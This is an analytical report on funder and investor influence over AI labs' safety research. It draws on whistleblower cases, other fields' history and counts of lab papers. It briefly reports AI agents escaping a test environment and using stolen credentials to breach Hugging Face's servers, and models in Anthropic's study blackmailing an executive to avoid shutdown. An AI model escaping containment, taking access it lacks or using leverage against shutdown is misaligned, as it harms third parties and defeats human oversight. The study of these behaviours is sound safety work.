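In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and people who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

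Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested shares and that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, disputed Altman's account in a declaration for *Musk v. Altman*, writing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and was supporting one side of the lawsuit, but he had lived through the events he described.

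OpenAI could benefit from the threat without carrying it out, as long as former employees believed it might. The secrecy clause made matters worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

This was a written rule, so nobody had to guess what OpenAI wanted. The rule protected OpenAI from criticism, and there is no sign that Microsoft or any other investor asked for it. But investors made it more powerful, because the price they would pay for the shares determined how much a critic stood to lose. The rule may also have protected investors, because critics would have found it hard to criticise OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft without disparaging OpenAI.

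After OpenAI dropped the terms, former staff criticised it more openly. Markov was one of twelve who filed a brief in the lawsuit in April 2025. The terms may have kept some of them from speaking out earlier, but they also had something new to criticise, OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

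About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been involved in the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

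The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

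They addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they said that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Nobody has shown that an investor played any part in the dismissals. The dispute is between OpenAI and its employees, and even Balesni's explanation is about the company's own interests. OpenAI may be right about the breach. An investigation into a break-in at another company involves information a lab has good reason to protect, and an employer often cannot publish its evidence against named people.

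The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators, whichever side is right. If staff don't know what the three researchers did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are still safe, and the cautious ones will avoid all but the blandest. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff what they may share with METR, without discussing the three cases. So far, the only evidence that staff are holding back comes from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in the dispute but also know their former colleagues well.

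### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect staff from being punished for reporting illegal conduct. California's general law, for instance, protects employees who tell a manager or a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. This leaves out many of the things that worry safety researchers. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes the same point, noting that governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that concerned the signatories. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

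California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon. These employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, such as a large lab ignoring the safety framework that the law requires it to publish.

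The law covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

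| What a safety employee tells the attorney general | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| The model can help someone make a biological weapon, and managers are ignoring it | Yes, with reasonable grounds |
| The lab is not following its published safety framework | Yes, with reasonable grounds |
| Fraudsters get past the filters on an investor's cloud platform | Probably not, because the harm is of the wrong kind |
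| Safety research gets too little compute | No, unless the lab is breaking a commitment in its framework |
| The lab depends too heavily on one cloud provider | No |

SB 53 would not protect the same reports if staff made them to a journalist. The law does not list outside evaluators either, so talking to METR would not by itself have protected the three OpenAI researchers.

Courts can handle reports of danger more easily than disagreements over priorities. A judge can examine whether an employee had good grounds to think a model was dangerous, but would need a view on how much compute safety research deserves to decide whether a lab neglects it. A law that protected every complaint about priorities would also let almost any disappointed researcher challenge a later dismissal. But much of the criticism an investor might dislike concerns priorities, contracts or market power.

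Labs could protect such criticism. The *Right to Warn* letter asked them to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks, and never to punish critics by interfering with their vested shares. Those commitments would have ruled out OpenAI's old exit terms, but they would not help the employee in the earlier example, whose $100,000 expected loss came entirely from unvested shares. A lab could let dismissed safety staff keep a further year's shares. This would make criticism less risky, but it would also reward some people dismissed for good reason.

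## What has funder influence looked like in other fields?

Researchers have studied funders' influence on medicine, food science and journalism for decades, and a few have found ways to count missing work. Their studies give some idea of how large these effects can be and which omissions outsiders can detect, but they can't show what happens inside an AI lab.

### Questions

In 2018, Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a scoping review of research on whether industry money changes the questions scientists ask. A scoping review maps the studies on a subject without combining their results into a single estimate. This one covered research in any field up to September 2017 and included 36 studies.

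| Method | Studies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing research topics by funder | 19 | Industry favoured work on things it could sell |
| Reading internal company documents | 7 | Companies funded topics that supported their legal and policy positions |
| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Researchers generally knew that sponsors could affect their choice of topic |

Bero later told a workshop that sponsors' research agendas rarely match public health needs (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023).

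The 19 comparisons of topics are weak evidence of influence. A drug company has an obvious reason to pay for research on drugs, and if public money covers diet and exercise, the field as a whole may not be neglecting anything. The company may also have picked scientists who already wanted to study drugs. Internal documents are better evidence of motives, but they often become public through lawsuits, so they come mainly from industries that people already suspected.

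An industry can skew a field even if every study it pays for is sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, which looked at projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects studied physical inactivity, and 10% studied highly processed food. A company that sells sugary drinks would rather have people blame obesity on too little exercise, and a careful study of exercise is unlikely to embarrass it. *The Science for Profit Model* (2021) calls such research "safe" for the company because of the research's focus, however good the methods are.

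But those percentages have no comparison group. Exercise scientists would study exercise no matter who funded them, so the figures do not show how many studies of processed food they would have done with other funding.

The sugar industry's work on tooth decay is closer to the AI lab case because it concerned the agenda of a whole research programme. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, examined the industry's internal documents and a US government programme against tooth decay that began in 1971. The industry had paid for research on a vaccine against decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque. According to *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, this funding successfully diverted attention from ways of getting people to eat less sugar. But a vaccine would have been valuable if it had worked,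 and some scientists may sincerely have thought it more promising than persuading children to give up sweets.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that studies of universities disagree about whether working with industry skews research agendas at all. Most rely on case studies or on interviews and surveys, in which researchers who report no outside influence on their choices may be right or may not have noticed it.

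### Studies stopped

*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses industry documents to reconstruct Project 259, an experiment at the University of Birmingham in England. The Sugar Research Foundation, a US industry body, paid the researcher W.F.R. Pover $29,304 for it between June 1968 and September 1970, about $188,000 in 2016 dollars.

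The foundation wanted to know whether gut bacteria explained why sugar and starch affected blood fats differently. Pover compared ordinary rats with rats that had grown up without gut bacteria. An early experiment unexpectedly found that rats fed starch had higher urine levels of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase than rats fed sugar. Other scientists had linked this enzyme to bladder cancer. The foundation's representatives found the early results "of particular interest".

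In August 1970, Pover reported that triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats fed sugar. To prove that bacteria mattered, he had to expose the same rats to bacteria and see whether their triglycerides rose. This would take about 12 weeks more than his funding allowed. In September, John Hickson, a senior official at the foundation, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil". The foundation did not pay for the extra weeks, and Kearns and colleagues could find no published results.

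The industry had reason to worry about the findings. Under a 1958 US law, evidence that a food caused cancer in animals was grounds for removing it from the official list of safe foods. In October 1969, the Food and Drug Administration removed cyclamates from the list after rats developed bladder tumours. Cyclamates were artificial sweeteners that had taken customers from sugar.

None of the documents that Kearns and colleagues quote gives a commercial motive for ending the project. The foundation had originally approved 15 months of funding and had paid for 27, so a funder with no interest in sugar might also have lost patience. Kearns and colleagues argue that the quality of the work was not the problem, because the foundation had visited the laboratory and still described the results as informative in 1974. They concede that they don't know why Pover never published. He may have failed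 to find other funding, or finished the experiment and found nothing publishable.

The low cost of finishing the project makes a commercial motive more plausible. At the project's average rate of spending, another 12 weeks would have cost about $3,000, a tenth of what the foundation had already paid. A funder who mainly wanted the answer would probably have paid it. The foundation knew that Pover had no new funder, but the documents do not show that it told him what to find or forbade him to publish. The case therefore falls between influence by instruction and influence by omission.

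A company can also reserve a contractual right to end a study. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) looked for such rights in research funded by Coca-Cola. US Right to Know, a campaign group that Ruskin helps run, had sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries. The 87,013 pages it received included five research agreements, with institutions in Louisiana, South Carolina, Washington and Toronto.

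The South Carolina agreement let Coca-Cola end the study with 15 days' notice and without giving a reason. If the company had ended a Louisiana study of what people drink while exercising in the heat, the researchers would have had to stop at once and hand over their unfinished work. Coca-Cola could comment on drafts before publication, but researchers could generally reject its comments. Tommy Coggins, an official at the University of South Carolina, wrote that the company had "a substantial say" in how researchers there did the work. He added that this was neither wrong nor unusual.

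Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these rights to bury an unwelcome result. The company apparently dropped one exercise programme without telling the researchers why, but nothing connected that decision to their findings. At the University of Toronto, John Sievenpiper objected to a clause that would have let Coca-Cola approve or reject any communication about its grant, and the company agreed to replace it with a promise that both sides would consult in good faith. Coca-Cola told The BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding depend on the outcome.

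Scientists who ran a Coca-Cola-funded study of childhood obesity give a similar account in *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)*. They write that the company had no role in the study's design, analysis or the decision to publish, and required only that the study be global. Three of Steele's co-authors had earlier read emails between Coca-Cola and the study's leaders, and Steele and colleagues cite that earlier work as evidence that researchers tried to please the company. Both accounts could be true, since scientists may want to please a funder who has no formal say over their work.

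A right that nobody has used is hard to interpret, as with the cloud providers' contracts. Steele and colleagues also saw only what public bodies released, so they may have missed the worst contracts. They wanted companies to publish complete lists of the studies they had ended early, so that outsiders could see how often this happens.

### Results withheld

Researchers studying antidepressants already had an outside list of trials. A company seeking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application. It must also record in advance how it will measure success, then report the results by that method and supply the raw data. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never appear in a journal and results that published papers leave out.

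For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues searched for a journal article matching each trial. When they found none, they contacted the company, if necessary by certified letter with a deadline.

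| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's view emphasised some other, positive result. Nine left out the outcome the trial was designed to measure, and the other two gave it less prominence.

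The missing results also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference in average improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual patients vary. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the drugs did work better than a placebo, but the journals overstated the effect by about a third. Small trials do not explain the gap, because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients.

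This design works because the FDA compiled its list for another purpose, before anyone decided what to publish. Without the list, an outsider would have seen 51 published trials, 48 of them apparently successful, and could not have known that 23 were missing. Polsby's objection that an investigator can choose any non-event and call it significant does not apply here either, because Turner and colleagues did not choose which trials were on the list.

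Turner and colleagues could not tell from the FDA's list whether results went unpublished because authors and companies had failed to submit articles, because journals had rejected them, or both. Their study also had no comparison group of trials without a commercial sponsor. The list includes only trials that a company chose to run, so it omits questions that no company studied.

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review that combined 75 studies comparing trials by funder, covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded trials produced favourable results more often. Withholding bad results could cause this, but so could the choice of what to test. In a 2006 overview, most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of the same drug. Even when published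 in full, such trials don't show whether a competitor's drug is better.

Study results sometimes differ little by funder. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported 3.2% more positive findings than other studies. Research on grains accounted for most of that difference.

Antidepressant reporting has also improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with roughly one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The articles still exaggerated the average effect, but half as much as before (by 0.05).

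New rules may have helped get negative trials published. Public registration of trials became mandatory in 2005, and a 2007 US law made companies report results. All five negative trials of the antidepressant vilazodone remained unpublished, and Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of them. All four negative trials of another antidepressant, vortioxetine, had registry numbers and appeared in journals. But different companies developed the two drugs, and trials of the newer drugs were typically about three times as large as trials of the older ones, which may have made them easier to publish.

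### Coverage

Advertisers help pay for a newspaper as a whole, much as an investor helps pay for a lab. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie et al., 2021) studied how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Readers want to know whether their cars are dangerous, so a newspaper trying only to please its readers would have had no reason to give its advertisers' recalls less coverage.

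Car recalls are public, so researchers have a list of stories that any newspaper could have run, whoever its advertisers are. Suppose one newspaper carries many advertisements from carmaker X and few from carmaker Y, while a second does the opposite. If X's recalls were dull, both newspapers would neglect them. If the first newspaper had little interest in cars, it would neglect Y's recalls too. If each newspaper gives less coverage to recalls by the carmaker that advertises in it more, dependence on advertising becomes a more likely explanation. This comes close to comparing the same organisation under different funders, which is the comparison needed to detect influence by omission.

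Beattie and colleagues' result does not show whether a carmaker complained to an editor or the editor held back unprompted. Carmakers might also choose to advertise in newspapers that already treat them gently. Using advertising from before the recall reduces that problem but does not remove it, because a newspaper may have been friendly for years before that advertising ran.

Factors other than money also affect which scandals make the news. *How the Media Shows Bias When Covering Corporate Misconduct* (Stäbler and Fischer, 2020) examines more than 1,000 cases of wrongdoing by brands and finds that coverage depended partly on how popular the brand was and whether the company was foreign. It also warns of a conflict of interest when the media ignore wrongdoing by their advertising partners. A researcher who compared coverage of a newspaper's advertisers with coverage of other companies, without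 accounting for popularity and nationality, could easily mistake the effects of those factors for advertiser influence.

The clearest evidence against a funder effect concerns companies that own both newspapers and film studios. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) examined film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp, which also owned the 20th Century Fox studio, and by Time Warner. News Corp's critics gave Fox films higher ratings than other studios' films. But those critics may have liked the kind of film Fox made, so the paper used a matching method to separate taste from bias.

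DellaVigna and Hermle found no systematic bias in media outlets' reviews of films from sister studios. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they report that they could rule out an effect as small as one extra star, out of four, for every 13 films. They also tested for bias by omission and found no systematic evidence that outlets were more likely to review a sister studio's film if it was good. They concluded that critics' need to protect their reputations in a competitive business kept them honest.

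An owner has more power over a newspaper than an advertiser does, yet the bias appeared with advertisers and not with owners. This may be because readers can detect a misleading review more easily than an omission. They can check a glowing film review by seeing the film or reading other critics, but they may never find out that their newspaper left out a recall. If that is the reason, influence by omission is most likely where the audience cannot notice what is missing, as with outsiders who cannot test an unreleased AI model.

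### How well does the comparison with AI labs hold?

Project 259 and the Coca-Cola contracts are probably the least useful parallels. The sugar industry could end Pover's experiment by withholding a small payment. A cloud provider funds a whole lab, so it usually has no separate payment to withhold from a safety study.

However, general funding can affect more topics. A university scientist who dislikes Coca-Cola's terms can turn down the grant and study something else with other money, but a researcher at a lab cannot turn down the investor's share of the budget. In this respect, labs are more like newspapers than university departments.

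Pressure on a whole organisation can reach individual researchers through their colleagues. In *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, an interview study of government environmental scientists, a Finnish interviewee said that researchers learned that "you will have it nicer when you are on our side", meaning the side of economic interest groups. According to the interviewee, some researchers belonged to those groups' inner circles, and colleagues would remark that certain things could not be said. This is one person's account, based partly on stories heard from others, and state research institutes answer to different people than AI labs do. But it describes one way an outside interest could affect scientists it does not pay directly.

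The antidepressant trials are more relevant to labs' own incentives than to investors' influence, because the companies that paid for the trials also sold the drugs. The nearest equivalent is a lab that withholds bad results about its own model, which it might do under any investor. Beattie and colleagues did not have to separate an advertiser's interest in hiding a recall from the newspaper's own, because newspapers don't sell cars.

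A lab's self-interest could easily hide its investor's influence. Suppose a lab has 100 findings that would embarrass both itself and its investor, and it would withhold 70 of them to protect its own sales. If concern for the investor leads it to withhold a tenth of the other 30, the investor accounts for only three of the 73 findings withheld. Suppose another 100 findings would embarrass only the investor, and the lab has no reason of its own to hide them. The same concern would lead it to withhold ten of these, all because of the investor. A study that mixed the two kinds of finding would mostly measure the lab's self-interest.

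The published research may also make funder influence look more common than it is. Researchers tend to investigate industries that already have a bad reputation, such as tobacco and sugar, and those who look for influence and find none may have more trouble publishing. DellaVigna and Hermle published their negative result in a leading economics journal, but without a complete list of studies that looked for funder influence, nobody knows how many negative results went unpublished.

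## What does the record of AI labs show so far?

Nobody has a complete list of the studies AI labs could have published, comparable to the one the FDA had for drug trials. Researchers have instead counted the papers labs did publish and compared them with university research.

### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly about systems that produce text. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, and 1,178 of them were about safety and reliability.

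To find them, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half the papers. A language model then filtered out most of the rest and sorted the remainder into eight categories, such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing, interpretability, and risks after deployment. If a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers divided credit among the institutions in proportion to each one's share of the authors.

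By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies did not neglect safety as a whole. They concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before a model reaches customers, and research in both areas grew quickly. They published little on policy or on the effects of products in use, and left research on ethics and bias largely to universities.

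Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for terms related to eight high-risk subjects. They found matches in about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

| Subject | Companies' papers | Share of their total | Universities' papers | Share of their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
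| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Disclosure and audits | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference. Without those two topics, the companies' share would be about 3.5% and the universities' 3.2%. Several of the universities have medical schools, so their greater output on medicine is unsurprising. Companies published proportionally twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, both of which paying customers notice.

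Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" risks that appear after deployment. Judging by their figures, universities seem to neglect most of these risks about as much. Only about 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt in any depth with models in use, and companies and universities each produced roughly half of those.

Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. A lab that never tests the filters on its investor's cloud platform is therefore like nearly everyone else, including universities with no cloud investor. But universities rarely have the logs needed for such a test, so the lack of university research does not show that a lab with better access would also have ignored the subject.

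Anthropic's own research has a similar gap. The company built a tool called Clio to study how people use its models without exposing their private conversations. According to Strauss and colleagues, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that connected their own software to its models. The excluded businesses included those that bought directly from Anthropic as well as customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the cloud providers' control of their logs cannot fully explain the gap.

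### What the count leaves out

Strauss and colleagues counted only published research and excluded system cards, so they missed many of the labs' safety tests. They also did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted its work.

A language model that reads only titles and abstracts will misclassify some papers. Strauss and colleagues note that the model put several well-known papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment, which made the category for risks after deployment look smaller than it was. The search for high-risk subjects also missed any paper that described a subject without using the search terms.

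The study's main weakness as evidence on investor influence is that it did not record who had invested in whom. It treated Microsoft and OpenAI simply as two companies, and it left out Amazon. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a school of thought that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. They did not test either explanation against investor pressure, and their data would hardly have allowed it. The companies' papers on high-risk subjects totaled 67 after adjusting for authorship, or fewer than three a year for each company.

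### Earlier and later counts

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined a narrower set of 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

About 39% of the papers dealt with using human feedback to train models, and 24% dealt with interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Only one paper concerned "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. None covered safety when several AI systems interact, or "control", which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

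Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on this test because it makes chatbots more helpful. But a company that uses model organisms to prove its models can deceive people may alarm the public, encourage new rules and make itself easier to sue, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this research.

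That forecast now looks too pessimistic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provided mentors for outside researchers working on model organisms and control. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also extended an existing list of companies' papers on extreme risks through May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
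|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to judge the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. It found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, while the institute's numbers moved the other way between 2024 and 2025. Both could be right, since a share can fall while a number rises, but a reader also pointed out that Finke had missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. If leaving out one blog can affect a lab's apparent trend this much, we can't conclude much from small differences between labs.

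### Four explanations for the gaps

Investor dependence is one of at least four possible reasons why a lab might publish little on a subject. The others are the lab's commercial interests, its researchers' interests and strengths, and work it has done but not published. Comparison with Meta and Google can help separate these reasons because neither company has an outside cloud provider as a major investor.

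| Explanation | What it predicts for Meta and Google | What it predicts for OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investor dependence | Meta studies harms linked to cloud platforms more freely. Google may not, because it sells cloud services itself. | Both avoid findings that could hurt their cloud investors |
| The lab's own commercial interest | Both avoid findings that could hurt their own products | The same |
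| Researchers' tastes and skills | Topics follow each company's founders and staff | The same |
| Unpublished work | Gaps shrink once internal work is counted | The same |

Meta is the better comparison for investor dependence because it earns most of its money from advertising. It has published far fewer papers on extreme risks than OpenAI or Anthropic. The number Anthropic published each year nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Amazon and Google were increasing their investments. So dependence on a cloud provider does not seem to stop a lab from doing safety research in general.

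But research on extreme risks rarely threatens a cloud provider in particular. A fair test would compare how often each company studies data centre security, or misuse by customers who buy models through a cloud platform. Strauss and colleagues give figures on high-risk subjects only for all five companies combined. Delaney and colleagues excluded research on making models harder to steal. They also left out Meta, which would make the best comparison, so the data on it are the poorest.

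**Commercial interest** explains more of the record. It fits the large amount of work on human feedback and accuracy, both of which make products easier to sell. It also fits Google DeepMind's research on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues link to Google's wish to sell secure cloud services. In this case, a cloud provider's commercial interest led to more security research, and a cloud investor could encourage the same work at another lab.

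Meta's treatment of critics also points to self-interest, since Meta had no cloud investor to please. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Still, labs now support more work on model organisms than self-interest would lead us to expect.

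Some of that work probably reflects **researchers' tastes**. Delaney and colleagues counted 12 interpretability papers from Anthropic, and they suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than general corporate incentives do. They also note that concern about large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three labs. That could help explain why those labs publish more on extreme risks than Meta does. But tastes still depend partly on money, because a lab's managers decide whom to hire and promote.

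Unpublished work accounts for some gaps. Delaney and colleagues expected labs to keep more of their research on resisting attacks private for security reasons. Their search also missed some published work because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right words. They found no papers on safety among interacting AI systems, for example, but they knew that DeepMind had a team working on multiplayer games and had published tests of how AI systems cooperate.

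Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules fit this explanation too. Strauss and colleagues found that the lab's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Finke mentions safety researchers there who reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. But output also fell at Microsoft and at three of the six universities, so DeepMind's rules cannot explain all of the decline.

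Finding unpublished work would not rule out investor influence, because a lab may have withheld it to protect an investor.

### When labs publish embarrassing results

AI labs publish quite a lot about failures of their own models. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems, and Anthropic has described people using Claude to write malware, run fraudulent recruitment schemes and manage networks of political bots. Such failures reduce the value of every investor's shares, so these reports suggest that dependence has not made labs generally reluctant to publish bad news.

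Anthropic was also frank in its prospectus, where it warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Like the prospectus's other warnings, this is weaker evidence than a voluntarily published paper.

Results about an investor's own products are more informative. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In one experiment, a model managed email at an invented company, and the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, the same rate as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic named Google's model even though Google was already one of its largest investors.

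Anthropic's test of Gemini counts against the idea that Anthropic avoids everything that might annoy Google. But Gemini competes with Claude, so Anthropic also had something to gain from the test. The result was not especially awkward for Google, because both companies' models did equally badly, and the experiment did not concern Google's cloud business.

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models, and Finke's count missed a post summarizing the results. The labs published their findings in 2025, before Microsoft invested in Anthropic and Amazon invested in OpenAI. Repeating the exercise now that the labs share both investors would be a better test of independence.

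### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic put a large part of its business at risk by refusing to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. The day before its deadline in late February, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

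President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The contract was worth only about $200 million, around 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was a bigger threat because it could lead businesses with defence contracts to drop Claude. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

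Anthropic's cloud investors responded in different ways to its dispute with the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. An industry group that includes Amazon and the chip company Nvidia, another Anthropic investor, sent the Pentagon a letter expressing concern, but did not name Anthropic in it.

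Microsoft openly supported Anthropic by asking a federal court to suspend the designation temporarily (Associated Press, 2026). MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes a practical reason for the request, which is that Microsoft would otherwise have had to change its own products and contracts with the department immediately. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief for Anthropic. All three cloud companies kept offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence.

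Other investors pressed for a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) says that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors also approached people they knew in the administration. They told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted it to find a solution. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

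Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, and they disagreed about the refusal itself. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap opposed Anthropic's position, but Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the refusal was right even if it lost Anthropic money. Anthropic had about 270 investors, so it was unlikely to please all of them.

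The larger investors' silence is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Amazon sells services to the government, so Jassy may have been protecting Amazon's business when he declined to defend Anthropic. He also spoke to Amodei about the dispute, but his advice is not public.

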